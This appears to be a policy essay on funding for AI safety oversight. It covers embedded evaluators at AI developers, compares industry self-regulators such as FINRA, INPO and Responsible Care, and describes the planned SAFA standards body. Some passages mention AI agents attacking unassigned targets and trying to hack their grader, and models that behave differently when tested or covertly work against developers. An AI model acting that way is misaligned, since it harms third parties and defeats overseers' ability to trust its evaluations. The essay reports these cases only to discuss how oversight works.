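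One reason is that the model keeps everyone else's budget and preferences fixed, while in 2025 other Western governments were also cutting foreign aid and Argentina announced that it would leave WHO. Governments also seem to adjust to one another's spending much less closely than they do in the model, which fits economists' earlier doubts about crowding out. So a testing body with six government funders would be safer than one with a single funder, but it could still lose several at once if all six were under the same political or budgetary pressure.

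Events fit Keohane's prediction better. In May 2025, 124 countries approved a new agreement on pandemics without the United States, and revised rules on reporting health emergencies came into force that September. WHO's members kept making rules together while WHO was losing the staff who would help carry them out. The small group of states that Snidal thought possible has not formed, at least in the first two years.

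WHO also has little freedom to shift its remaining money to fill the gaps. Only 8 per cent of the voluntary funding supporting its budget in 2025 was fully flexible or tied only to a broad theme. Donors had earmarked the rest for purposes they chose.

### What money could not restart at once

In the model, payers buy a new amount of surveillance each year. In practice, much of the value of surveillance comes from archives, experienced staff and working relationships, which take years to build.

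FEWS NET, the US-funded famine early warning network, was offline for about six months. According to Devex's *Will the world's next famine go unseen?*, the network's main contractor, Chemonics, was owed at least $100 million by the US government and had laid off more than 60 per cent of its US staff. The network also relied on satellite and weather agencies that faced cuts. The UN's parallel system for classifying food crises was a poor substitute, because many of the aid groups that supplied its data had depended on USAID.

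The surveys had similar trouble. The archive holding forty years of their data depended on American funding, and ICF used its own money to keep it running. The company did not invite partners to host copies until May 2026. It has rehired only some of its staff and has paused the five-year process of updating the questionnaire. USAID's local staff used to talk regularly to health ministries about the next survey. Without them, some countries are no longer in touch, and a few may not know that the programme still exists.

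An AI testing institute that lost its funding could likewise lose its test records, its evaluators' experience and its access agreements with developers before a new funder arrived, even if that funder was willing to pay the whole budget. Storing copies elsewhere would protect the records cheaply, but keeping the evaluators and the agreements would be harder.

FEWS NET's problems continued after the United States resumed funding it. In the summer of 2026, it stopped updating its reports on Somalia and left Somalia, Afghanistan and Yemen, all countries to which the United States had cut aid, out of a regular forecast. Jeremy Konyndyk, a former senior USAID official, told NPR that the government did not want its own system to document the damage. The State Department replied that coverage had always varied with need, policy priorities, access and cost, and said that reporting on the three countries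 would resume in September. Whatever the motive, relying on a single funder let that funder decide which famines the network reported on.

### The government's reasons

In his executive order, Trump gave unequal payments as one reason for leaving WHO, complaining that China paid nearly 90 per cent less than the United States despite having a far larger population. That is not true of dues. For 2024 and 2025, China owed $181 million, about 31 per cent less than the $261 million the United States owed, according to Health Policy Watch.

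A gap near 90 per cent appears only when voluntary payments are counted along with dues, and the American government chose to make those payments and could have reduced them without leaving. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's economic output, so its 22 per cent of the dues and 15.6 per cent of the revenue do not look excessive. The complaint has more force against China, which has the world's second-largest economy and gave little beyond its dues.

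The argument about burdens applies much better to the measles laboratories, which served more than 150 countries while the United States paid almost all of the cost. But $8 million a year was a small burden, and a government that wanted others to share it could have reduced its payments gradually to give them time to organise.

The administration also accused WHO of mishandling the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Reuters' *WHO proposing to cut jobs and slash budget by a fifth*. Many member states that stayed have also called for reforms. These complaints were a reason to press WHO to change or to leave it, but they did not apply to household surveys or famine forecasts. The government's stated reasons for cutting the aid programmes were waste, accountability and the need to focus on national interests. Mirugwe accepts that foreign aid needed scrutiny and notes that researchers had rarely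 measured how much surveillance spending speeds up detection. Defenders therefore had less evidence of the programmes' value than one might expect after decades of funding.

The United States still wants information about outbreaks. KFF reports that the administration has been exploring agreements with individual countries to get it and has considered building its own detection system outside WHO. Such a system could become a club good, like the White House's framework for testing AI models. The United States might then spend as much on surveillance as it used to, while the rest of the world learned less from it.

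## AI developers that pay for outside evaluation or open their doors to it

When American funding for household surveys and measles laboratories ran out, foundations supplied most of the replacement money. AI oversight has another possible source of money because every frontier model, unlike the measles virus, comes from a company. That company holds the model's records, employs the people who trained it and decides who else may examine it before release.

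### What a developer gains

A company that invites outside scrutiny keeps some of the benefits. If an evaluator finds a dangerous fault before release, the developer avoids repairs, lawsuits and lost customers. A credible report can also win over a cautious buyer such as a bank, especially if rivals have nothing similar to show. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, gives related reasons in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). It says outside assessments can build confidence in safety claims, make the methods more independent and supplement a company's own expertise.

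Other benefits spread to the whole industry. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had told them to attack, and tried to hack the system grading their work. This became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face hosts AI models and data). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it. An accident at one company can frighten every developer's customers and lead to laws that apply to all of them. Likewise, if one company's careful conduct persuades legislators that no new law is needed, its careless rivals avoid regulation too.

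Suppose there are five similar developers and an outside assessment costs $5 million. Each assessment saves the company that buys it $4 million in expected losses from accidents, and saves each of the other four $1 million. A company that buys one alone loses $1 million. If all five buy one, each spends $5 million and avoids $8 million in expected losses. In Olson's terms they are an intermediate group, so they would have to strike a bargain. But if customers' trust makes having the only good report worth another $2 million in sales, the first company will pay without waiting for the others, though that advantage shrinks as rivals get reports of their own.

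The example also suggests that a developer may want its rivals examined as much as itself. It can't pay to have a competitor inspected, but it can ask the government to require an inspection. Amodei committed Anthropic to outside scrutiny and in the same essay called on governments to make other frontier developers accept the same. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, which would impose roughly that requirement. Such requests can be sincere and still serve the company, because a rule that binds everyone prevents rivals from saving money or time by avoiding scrutiny.

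### What developers supply

It is hard to tell how much developers spend on their own safety work. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always put "a substantial fraction" of its efforts into studying AI's risks, reducing them and informing the public about them, a phrase that could describe many different sums. Outside testing is better documented. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has given independent evaluators early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of deception, offensive hacking, the ability to plan laboratory work and the ability to act alone for long periods. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine testers from outside the developer, including the American and British government institutes and a team at Microsoft, which is itself a developer. Some evaluators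 could publish their own findings after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted them, while in other cases the company wrote the summary.

Developers give much of their support in kind. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. But it does use "significant free tokens" (developers usually charge for their models by the token, a unit of text). Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that OpenAI does not pay it for the work but covers the computing and provides devices and desks.

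Outside evaluation is a small expense for a frontier developer. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people in charge of them, has agreed to put six people inside OpenAI for four months. That is two years of one person's work, or about $700,000 at the rate IFP estimates for a specialist at CAISI. METR estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By comparison, OpenAI had costs of nearly $21 billion in a single quarter.

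For a developer, the main burden of outside evaluation is giving evaluators access. This may expose trade secrets, give thieves another route to the model, take up researchers' time and lead to an embarrassing report. Only the developer can grant this access. Even a foundation that could hire every good evaluator would have no right to examine an unreleased model.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. First, some of the worst risks may arise while the company uses a model internally, often long before release. Second, much depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging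 Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluation, but its first two points hold regardless.

Developers have often used their control over access to keep outside researchers out. In 2024, when researchers were campaigning for legal protection, the leading companies' terms of service prohibited outside safety research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research* describes this as an implicit threat to ban or sue researchers who did it. Companies have given more access to evaluators they choose themselves. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company provided its most capable internal model, including its raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. METR could disclose only the non-public information that the companies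 approved.

### The commitments of September 2026

Amodei's essay proposed three steps to slow the rate at which AI models improve. First, each frontier developer would give embedded evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished products. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

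Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same weekend. Later that month, the companies that signed the White House accord made a weaker promise to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work at the company. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the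 internal workings of models.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research | Six people with employee-like access; Anthropic can redact |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
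| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, by analysing the inside of the model | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

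METR published its first results from Anthropic on 5 November. They concerned AI's growing part in building its successors, which Amodei had given as one of his two main reasons for slowing down. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

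METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out the same day. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This partly contradicts Anthropic, and METR published it within weeks of starting work there. In the Gujarat audits, by contrast, the factories chose their own auditors, who passed nearly all of them. Anthropic chose METR too but, unlike the factories, does not pay its evaluator.

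### Letting rivals do the testing

Rubio-Licht reports that in September Elon Musk, who also runs an AI developer, wanted AI companies to test one another's models before release, and asked four big American developers and a few of the top Chinese ones to take part.

Rivals have the skills to find faults and a motive to look for them, but they also have reasons to exaggerate what they find, or to go easy on a company that will soon be testing them. A company that redacts what it publishes so that competitors can't use it, as Anthropic does, is unlikely to let those competitors inspect its training methods. Rivals could still test a nearly finished model from the outside, which would be useful and inexpensive, but Apollo considers that kind of test inadequate on its own. Musk's plan would probably be most useful for repeating other people's tests.

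### The evaluators' five conditions

On 18 September more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI scientists, and senior people from Transluce and other organisations that might embed evaluators. The letter sets five conditions, and the arrangements made since then meet them to different degrees.

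1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. No frontier developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find. METR and Transluce come close, since neither takes money from the company it is examining. Goodfire is a more doubtful case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarks that its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Accenture, which helps other businesses adopt AI, may also find it harder than a nonprofit to avoid having other dealings with developers.

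2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. OpenAI has four and Anthropic at least three, and METR has already published a disagreement, so this condition is the nearest to being met. But the range of subjects is narrow. None of the five arrangements in the table covers how chatbots treat distressed teenagers or what AI does to jobs. That is what one would expect of a payer that prefers some kinds of oversight to others.

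3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and should be able to speak to the company's board. Companies should redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. The terms are fairly open, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings. The evidence is much less open. Anthropic's redactions may fall within the permitted reasons, but they leave readers to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. OpenAI prevents Transluce from publishing anything about models that only OpenAI uses, although Apollo regards internal use as one of the main sources of danger.

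4. Companies should not be able to punish evaluators for unflattering results, whether by suing them or by cutting off their money. METR and Transluce are partly safe because their hosts don't pay them. A company can still decline to invite them back. Transluce's published terms include a route for complaints to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, but no promise against lawsuits.

5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who assess risks inside the company, including private conversations with staff. Anthropic describes METR's access as "employee-like". OpenAI has not met this condition, and Transluce says plainly that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

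The gap between Altman's promise and OpenAI's programme drew immediate criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, also bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule could prevent Apollo from repeating a false rumour, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what a worried employee can make public.

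OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily, but concluded that it did not fulfil Altman's pledge.

### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators in a company "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on its development decisions.

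The largest attempt to measure this is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which four researchers led by Stephen Casper published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models. They classified 211 of these as adverse, meaning that the finding concerned an identifiable model or developer and described a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own published frameworks. They then searched for public evidence that anyone had acted on the adverse findings.

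| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant risks with a specific, proportionate company response on the public record | 25 of 179 | 14 per cent |
| Significant risks without one | 154 of 179 | 86 per cent |
| Adverse findings that public policy took up in some documented way | 40 of 211 | 19 per cent |
| Adverse findings that led to binding action | 1 of 211 | Under 1 per cent |

Casper and colleagues counted a response only if the company had documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and publicly credited the finding. A developer that quietly fixed the fault was counted as not responding. Companies may have good reasons to keep quiet, since admitting a fault could help someone suing them. The true share of findings that led to a repair is therefore probably higher than 14 per cent, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.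 This is a problem for a hospital that has read about a fault and wants to know whether the model still has it.

The sample also ends just before the new arrangements began. Evaluators who work near the engineers may get problems fixed more easily than an academic who publishes a paper about a model already on sale. In October 2026, for instance, OpenAI extended its monitoring of its own AI systems after letting METR look for weaknesses in that monitoring. One case cannot show that embedding evaluators works in general, but the Belfer researchers seldom found changes of this kind on the public record. They recommend that AI oversight copy the formal duties that regulators impose in fields such as food, drugs and transport, where a company has to respond to a finding and someone checks that it did. Casper also signed the evaluators' letter, so his support for stronger oversight is public.

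### Access that a developer can withdraw

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't send its supervisor away, while Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

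METR lists 27 technical staff, so six people at Anthropic are equivalent to more than a fifth of them, and METR has now agreed to work inside OpenAI as well. If more developers invite outside evaluators, they will compete for the same few. Evaluators who accept these invitations will also have less time to examine companies that invite nobody.

Some AI developers have already changed their voluntary promises. OpenAI's programme was narrower than what Altman had pledged two months earlier. The Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's safety framework for its detail and its commitment to outside audits, but urged the company to reverse a change in the third version.

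Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that breaking a promise hurts a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes how this works in recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is an interested party, but his account fits events in September, when OpenAI promised almost at once to match Anthropic. The Hugging Face incident had also put OpenAI under pressure, so it is impossible to say how much competition contributed.

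Competition of this kind rewards developers for what outsiders can see. OpenAI quickly matched the announcement but only part of the access, and most customers will never read the terms. It helps that evaluators have the right to describe the limits on their work. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence. Restrictions on evaluators therefore become public, which makes them more likely to damage the developer's reputation.

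Investors might push a developer to support outside evaluation or to resist it. A company preparing to sell shares would not want its evaluators to quit, because buyers could take that as a sign of hidden trouble. But the same buyers want growth, and an investor who expects a test result to delay a profitable model has little reason to defend the evaluator who produced it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public with talk of a $30 trillion market while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slower pace. Karpf doubts that such a company should be trusted to police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

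Amodei relies partly on reputation, but the second essay also proposes legislation that would include embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits. In the example of the five developers, such a law would give each company what it wanted from the others and stop any from dropping out when business became difficult.

Without a law requiring outside evaluation, a developer may be able to end it without breaking a promise. Most of OpenAI's arrangements are pilots, and letting a pilot end on schedule looks much less like a withdrawal than removing the evaluators does. Transluce's six-week arrangement begins in early December 2026. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment based on broader access, but they have not settled the details.

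## Industry bodies funded by their largest members

OpenAI can let a pilot with an outside evaluator lapse without asking anyone. A company that joins an industry body with binding rules gives up some of that freedom, because its competitors have a reason to object if it stops following the rules. Such a body also spreads the cost of oversight across its members, and the largest usually pay the most. American stockbrokers, nuclear operators and chemical companies have each tried this, with very different results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want a similar body for frontier AI.

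### How a self-regulatory organisation works

A self-regulatory organisation is a private industry body that sets and enforces rules for its members. Members fund it through yearly fees, often based on revenue, and elect some or all of the board. The board adopts the rules, and inspectors, who may be the organisation's own staff or people on loan from other members, check whether members follow them. A member that breaks the rules may face a fine, suspension or expulsion. In some industries a government agency approves the rules and hears appeals, while in others the organisation answers only to its members.

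If the companies that pay most also choose the board, they can decide what the inspectors examine, which can lead directly to provision bias. How much the penalties matter depends on what membership is worth. A brokerage that loses its membership must stop dealing with the public, whereas a company that leaves an ordinary trade association may lose little more than the right to use a logo.

### Stockbrokers and FINRA

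The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokerage firms. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so firms cannot free-ride by staying out. FINRA charges its members according to their revenue, the number of brokers they register and the trading they do. The SEC approves its rules, inspects its work and can overturn its penalties.

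Governors who represent the public must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium-sized and large firms, so the biggest payers cannot fill them all. These rules may offer less protection than they seem to. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy mention worries about "composition drift", in which the public's representatives acquire conflicts of interest over time and the board's attention moves away from the public's priorities.

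FINRA does give the public a free online register of brokers' disciplinary records. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, used such records and found that about 7 per cent of advisers had a history of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of the advisers caught lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those who did were working in the industry again within a year. FINRA made the study possible by publishing its records, and the findings suggest that its penalties leave many offenders in the industry.

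Others make the same complaint about FINRA's treatment of large firms. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a former head of enforcement at FINRA thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over small investors. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA gave no firm its new "restricted" label for high-risk firms in the first year it could. SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved the label, but it gains from finding fault because it advises law firms that bring securities cases.

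FINRA's worst known failure concerned Allen Stanford, a financier who ran a $7 billion fraud. A committee of FINRA's board concluded in 2009 that at least five sources had warned FINRA's staff or their predecessors about Stanford between 2003 and 2005. A government supervisor can correct a private body's mistakes only if its own staff act on what they know, and the SEC, which supervises FINRA, did no better. The SEC's inspector general found that its examiners had suspected a fraud as early as 1997.

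### Nuclear operators and INPO

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. According to Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the companies believed another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against nuclear power and force every plant to close. A well-run company therefore had a direct financial interest in how the worst-run company behaved.

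About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants. The team watches people work and checks equipment and records, and INPO then grades the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives. The head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know they could lose their own plants because of it. The operators' shared insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums.

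Peer pressure was not always enough. At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, INPO spent years warning the owners about poor management, and little changed. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's directors to replace its leaders, and the top executives left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on the Commission's power to close plants, which INPO did not have.

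American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the 1990s than in 1980. INPO probably helped, and many people in the industry give it much of the credit, but nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without it. Every American operator joined, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the Commission tightened its own rules over the same period.

INPO's founders also had two advantages that AI companies lack. Most held local monopolies, so a company that taught another how to run a reactor lost no customers. But an AI company that shares what it knows about training a model helps a competitor, which is the reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's evidence. State regulators also let INPO's founders recover much of the cost of safety through electricity bills.

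INPO improves safety but gives the public little information. Its reports are confidential, which lets operators be frank with inspectors. People who live near a plant benefit if it becomes safer, but they cannot see its grade, so they have to trust the operators and the Commission. An AI body that copied INPO would supply a club good, and a hospital choosing a model would learn little from it.

### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

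The chemical industry had a similar shock in December 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide ran the plant. Within a few years the industry's main American trade association had adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and relations with neighbours, and required its members to accept them. But at first nobody outside a company checked whether it followed the codes, and the programme had no explicit penalties for members that did not.

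Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the federal register of toxic releases to compare members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, allowing for differences in size and type of production. The companies that joined tended to pollute more than others in the same line of business. Members did not then improve faster than non-members, and if anything improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that companies with poor records could use the programme's good name without doing what it required, and that industry rules are hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

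Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found something similar in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), which covers 1988 to 2001. Plants whose owners took part released about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants whose owners did not. But in a companion study of accidents in the same years, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they found that participation cut the likelihood of an accident by about two-thirds.

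One explanation for the difference is that an explosion at one plant makes the news and damages the whole industry, while most people never hear about a routine release of chemicals. If so, members followed the codes where a failure would hurt all of them and neglected the rest. An AI industry body might then work hard to prevent a spectacular accident while neglecting slower harms, such as the effect of chatbots on teenagers.

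### Why some industry bodies work better

| Body | Do companies have to join? | Penalties | Government agency behind it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Yes, by law | Fines, suspension, expulsion | SEC | Removes some offenders, accused of leniency towards large firms |
| INPO | Every American operator has joined | Exposure to other executives, higher premiums | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Safety improved, but its share of the credit is unknown |
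| Responsible Care, early years | Only to belong to the trade association | None explicit | None supervising the codes | No faster cut in pollution, but fewer accidents |
| SAFA, as planned | Not settled | Not set out | None | None yet |

INPO's members expected to share the consequences of one another's accidents, and a regulator could close a plant whose owners ignored INPO's advice. Brokers have less reason to fear one another's misconduct, because a customer cheated by one firm can move to another, so FINRA relies more heavily on legal powers. Early Responsible Care was voluntary and had no penalties or regulator behind it. Its members had only a shared reputation to protect, which seems to have been enough only to reduce accidents. It has the weakest record of the three, though three industries are too few to prove a rule.

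Government backing can also limit what a private body may do. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private organisation to put a company out of business without government review. An AI body that Congress authorised to keep models off the market might face the same objection unless a government agency could review its decisions first.

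### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes guidance and gives companies a place to compare safety methods, but it does not license models or punish anyone.

The Decoder's *AI Safety gets a push from Chris Meserole* reported that the Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropic partners had committed more than $10 million to the AI Safety Fund, which supports independent researchers around the world. Even if the philanthropists had paid nothing, that would come to roughly $2.5 million for each company. The total is about the same as the appropriation CAISI receives every year. The fund shows that large developers will pay a little for a shared good without being compelled to.

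### Hassabis's proposal and its rivals

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a much stronger body on 14 July 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes a standards body modelled on FINRA, funded by industry and supervised by the federal government. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for signs that a model deceives people. Once the tests proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew.

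Most of the board would be independent, and its members would include Turing Award winners and other experts as well as people from the industry, the government and open-source projects. The rules would cover every frontier model, open or closed, regardless of where its developer was based. Hassabis also thought companies would want their models to qualify, because being tested would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". Prestige would be one of Olson's side benefits, and it might persuade a company to join when it would otherwise let its rivals pay.

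Hassabis wanted the body to start work within months. Recent events had made the alternative, ad hoc government intervention, look unattractive. An export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. A developer facing such intervention might gladly pay for predictable rules, even if it didn't care about anyone else's safety.

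Hassabis's rivals preferred other arrangements, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with immediate power to block the release of a dangerous model. Altman wanted an American-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The forum would certify countries as well as companies, and those that complied would get access to frontier models and markets. All three agreed that outsiders should test frontier models before release, but they disagreed over who should make the final decision.

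Hassabis's plan still won wide support. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it and that Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who usually opposes technology regulation, thought it better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a safety research nonprofit, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme, but he wanted independent audits of whether companies had met the standards and a precise plan for making the scheme compulsory.

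The Trump administration considered a similar design. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a standards body under the SEC, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by Kahn. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. That makes it a convenient supervisor, although its staff know more about securities than about biological weapons. The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed the plan, and according to Stan, it also lacked enough support inside the administration.

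### The plan for SAFA

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had begun talking before officials told them to agree on standards. Their discussions began before Amodei's essay of September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described the plan to launch SAFA by the end of the year or early in 2027.

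SAFA would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting accidents. It would turn developers' existing safety promises into specific practices, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a Chinese account of the plan. It would also decide what qualifications outside auditors need. This could be its most powerful function, because whoever certifies auditors can exclude strict ones as well as incompetent ones.

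The organisers had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. 李 reports that some of the working group thought CAISI lacked the resources for the increasingly complex tests that frontier models need, and wanted to add to its work. They had not settled how the two bodies would divide the testing. If SAFA paid for tests that CAISI could not afford, total spending on testing would rise. But Congress might also treat SAFA's spending as a reason to keep CAISI's budget small, in which case private money would crowd out public money, the reverse of what economists usually expect.

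The working group's candidates for its leading positions reportedly included:

- Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026
- Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor

The group was considering Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano for scientific adviser. Barnes founded and runs METR, and Christiano advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The organisers had not approached everyone on the list, and some may no longer have been under consideration, though 金融界 reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Few people understand frontier testing as well as Barnes and Christiano do. But METR would presumably want SAFA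 to certify it as an auditor, and Christiano already helps to govern one of the companies SAFA would oversee, so either would have to stay out of some of SAFA's most important decisions.

SAFA's first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, although it could include them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would write the benchmarks used to decide which models qualify. The organisers had not settled who could become a member, and nobody had said what SAFA could do to a company that ignored its rules.

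By early December there was still no public report that SAFA had started work, and other initiatives had taken up parts of its agenda. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI, ordered work in October on a system for reporting AI incidents. SAFA had planned to write rules for such reporting. On 4 December, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reported on the ten Dumfries House Principles, pledges whose signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Companies evidently find it easier to sign principles than to set up an organisation that can inspect them.

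### The White House accord

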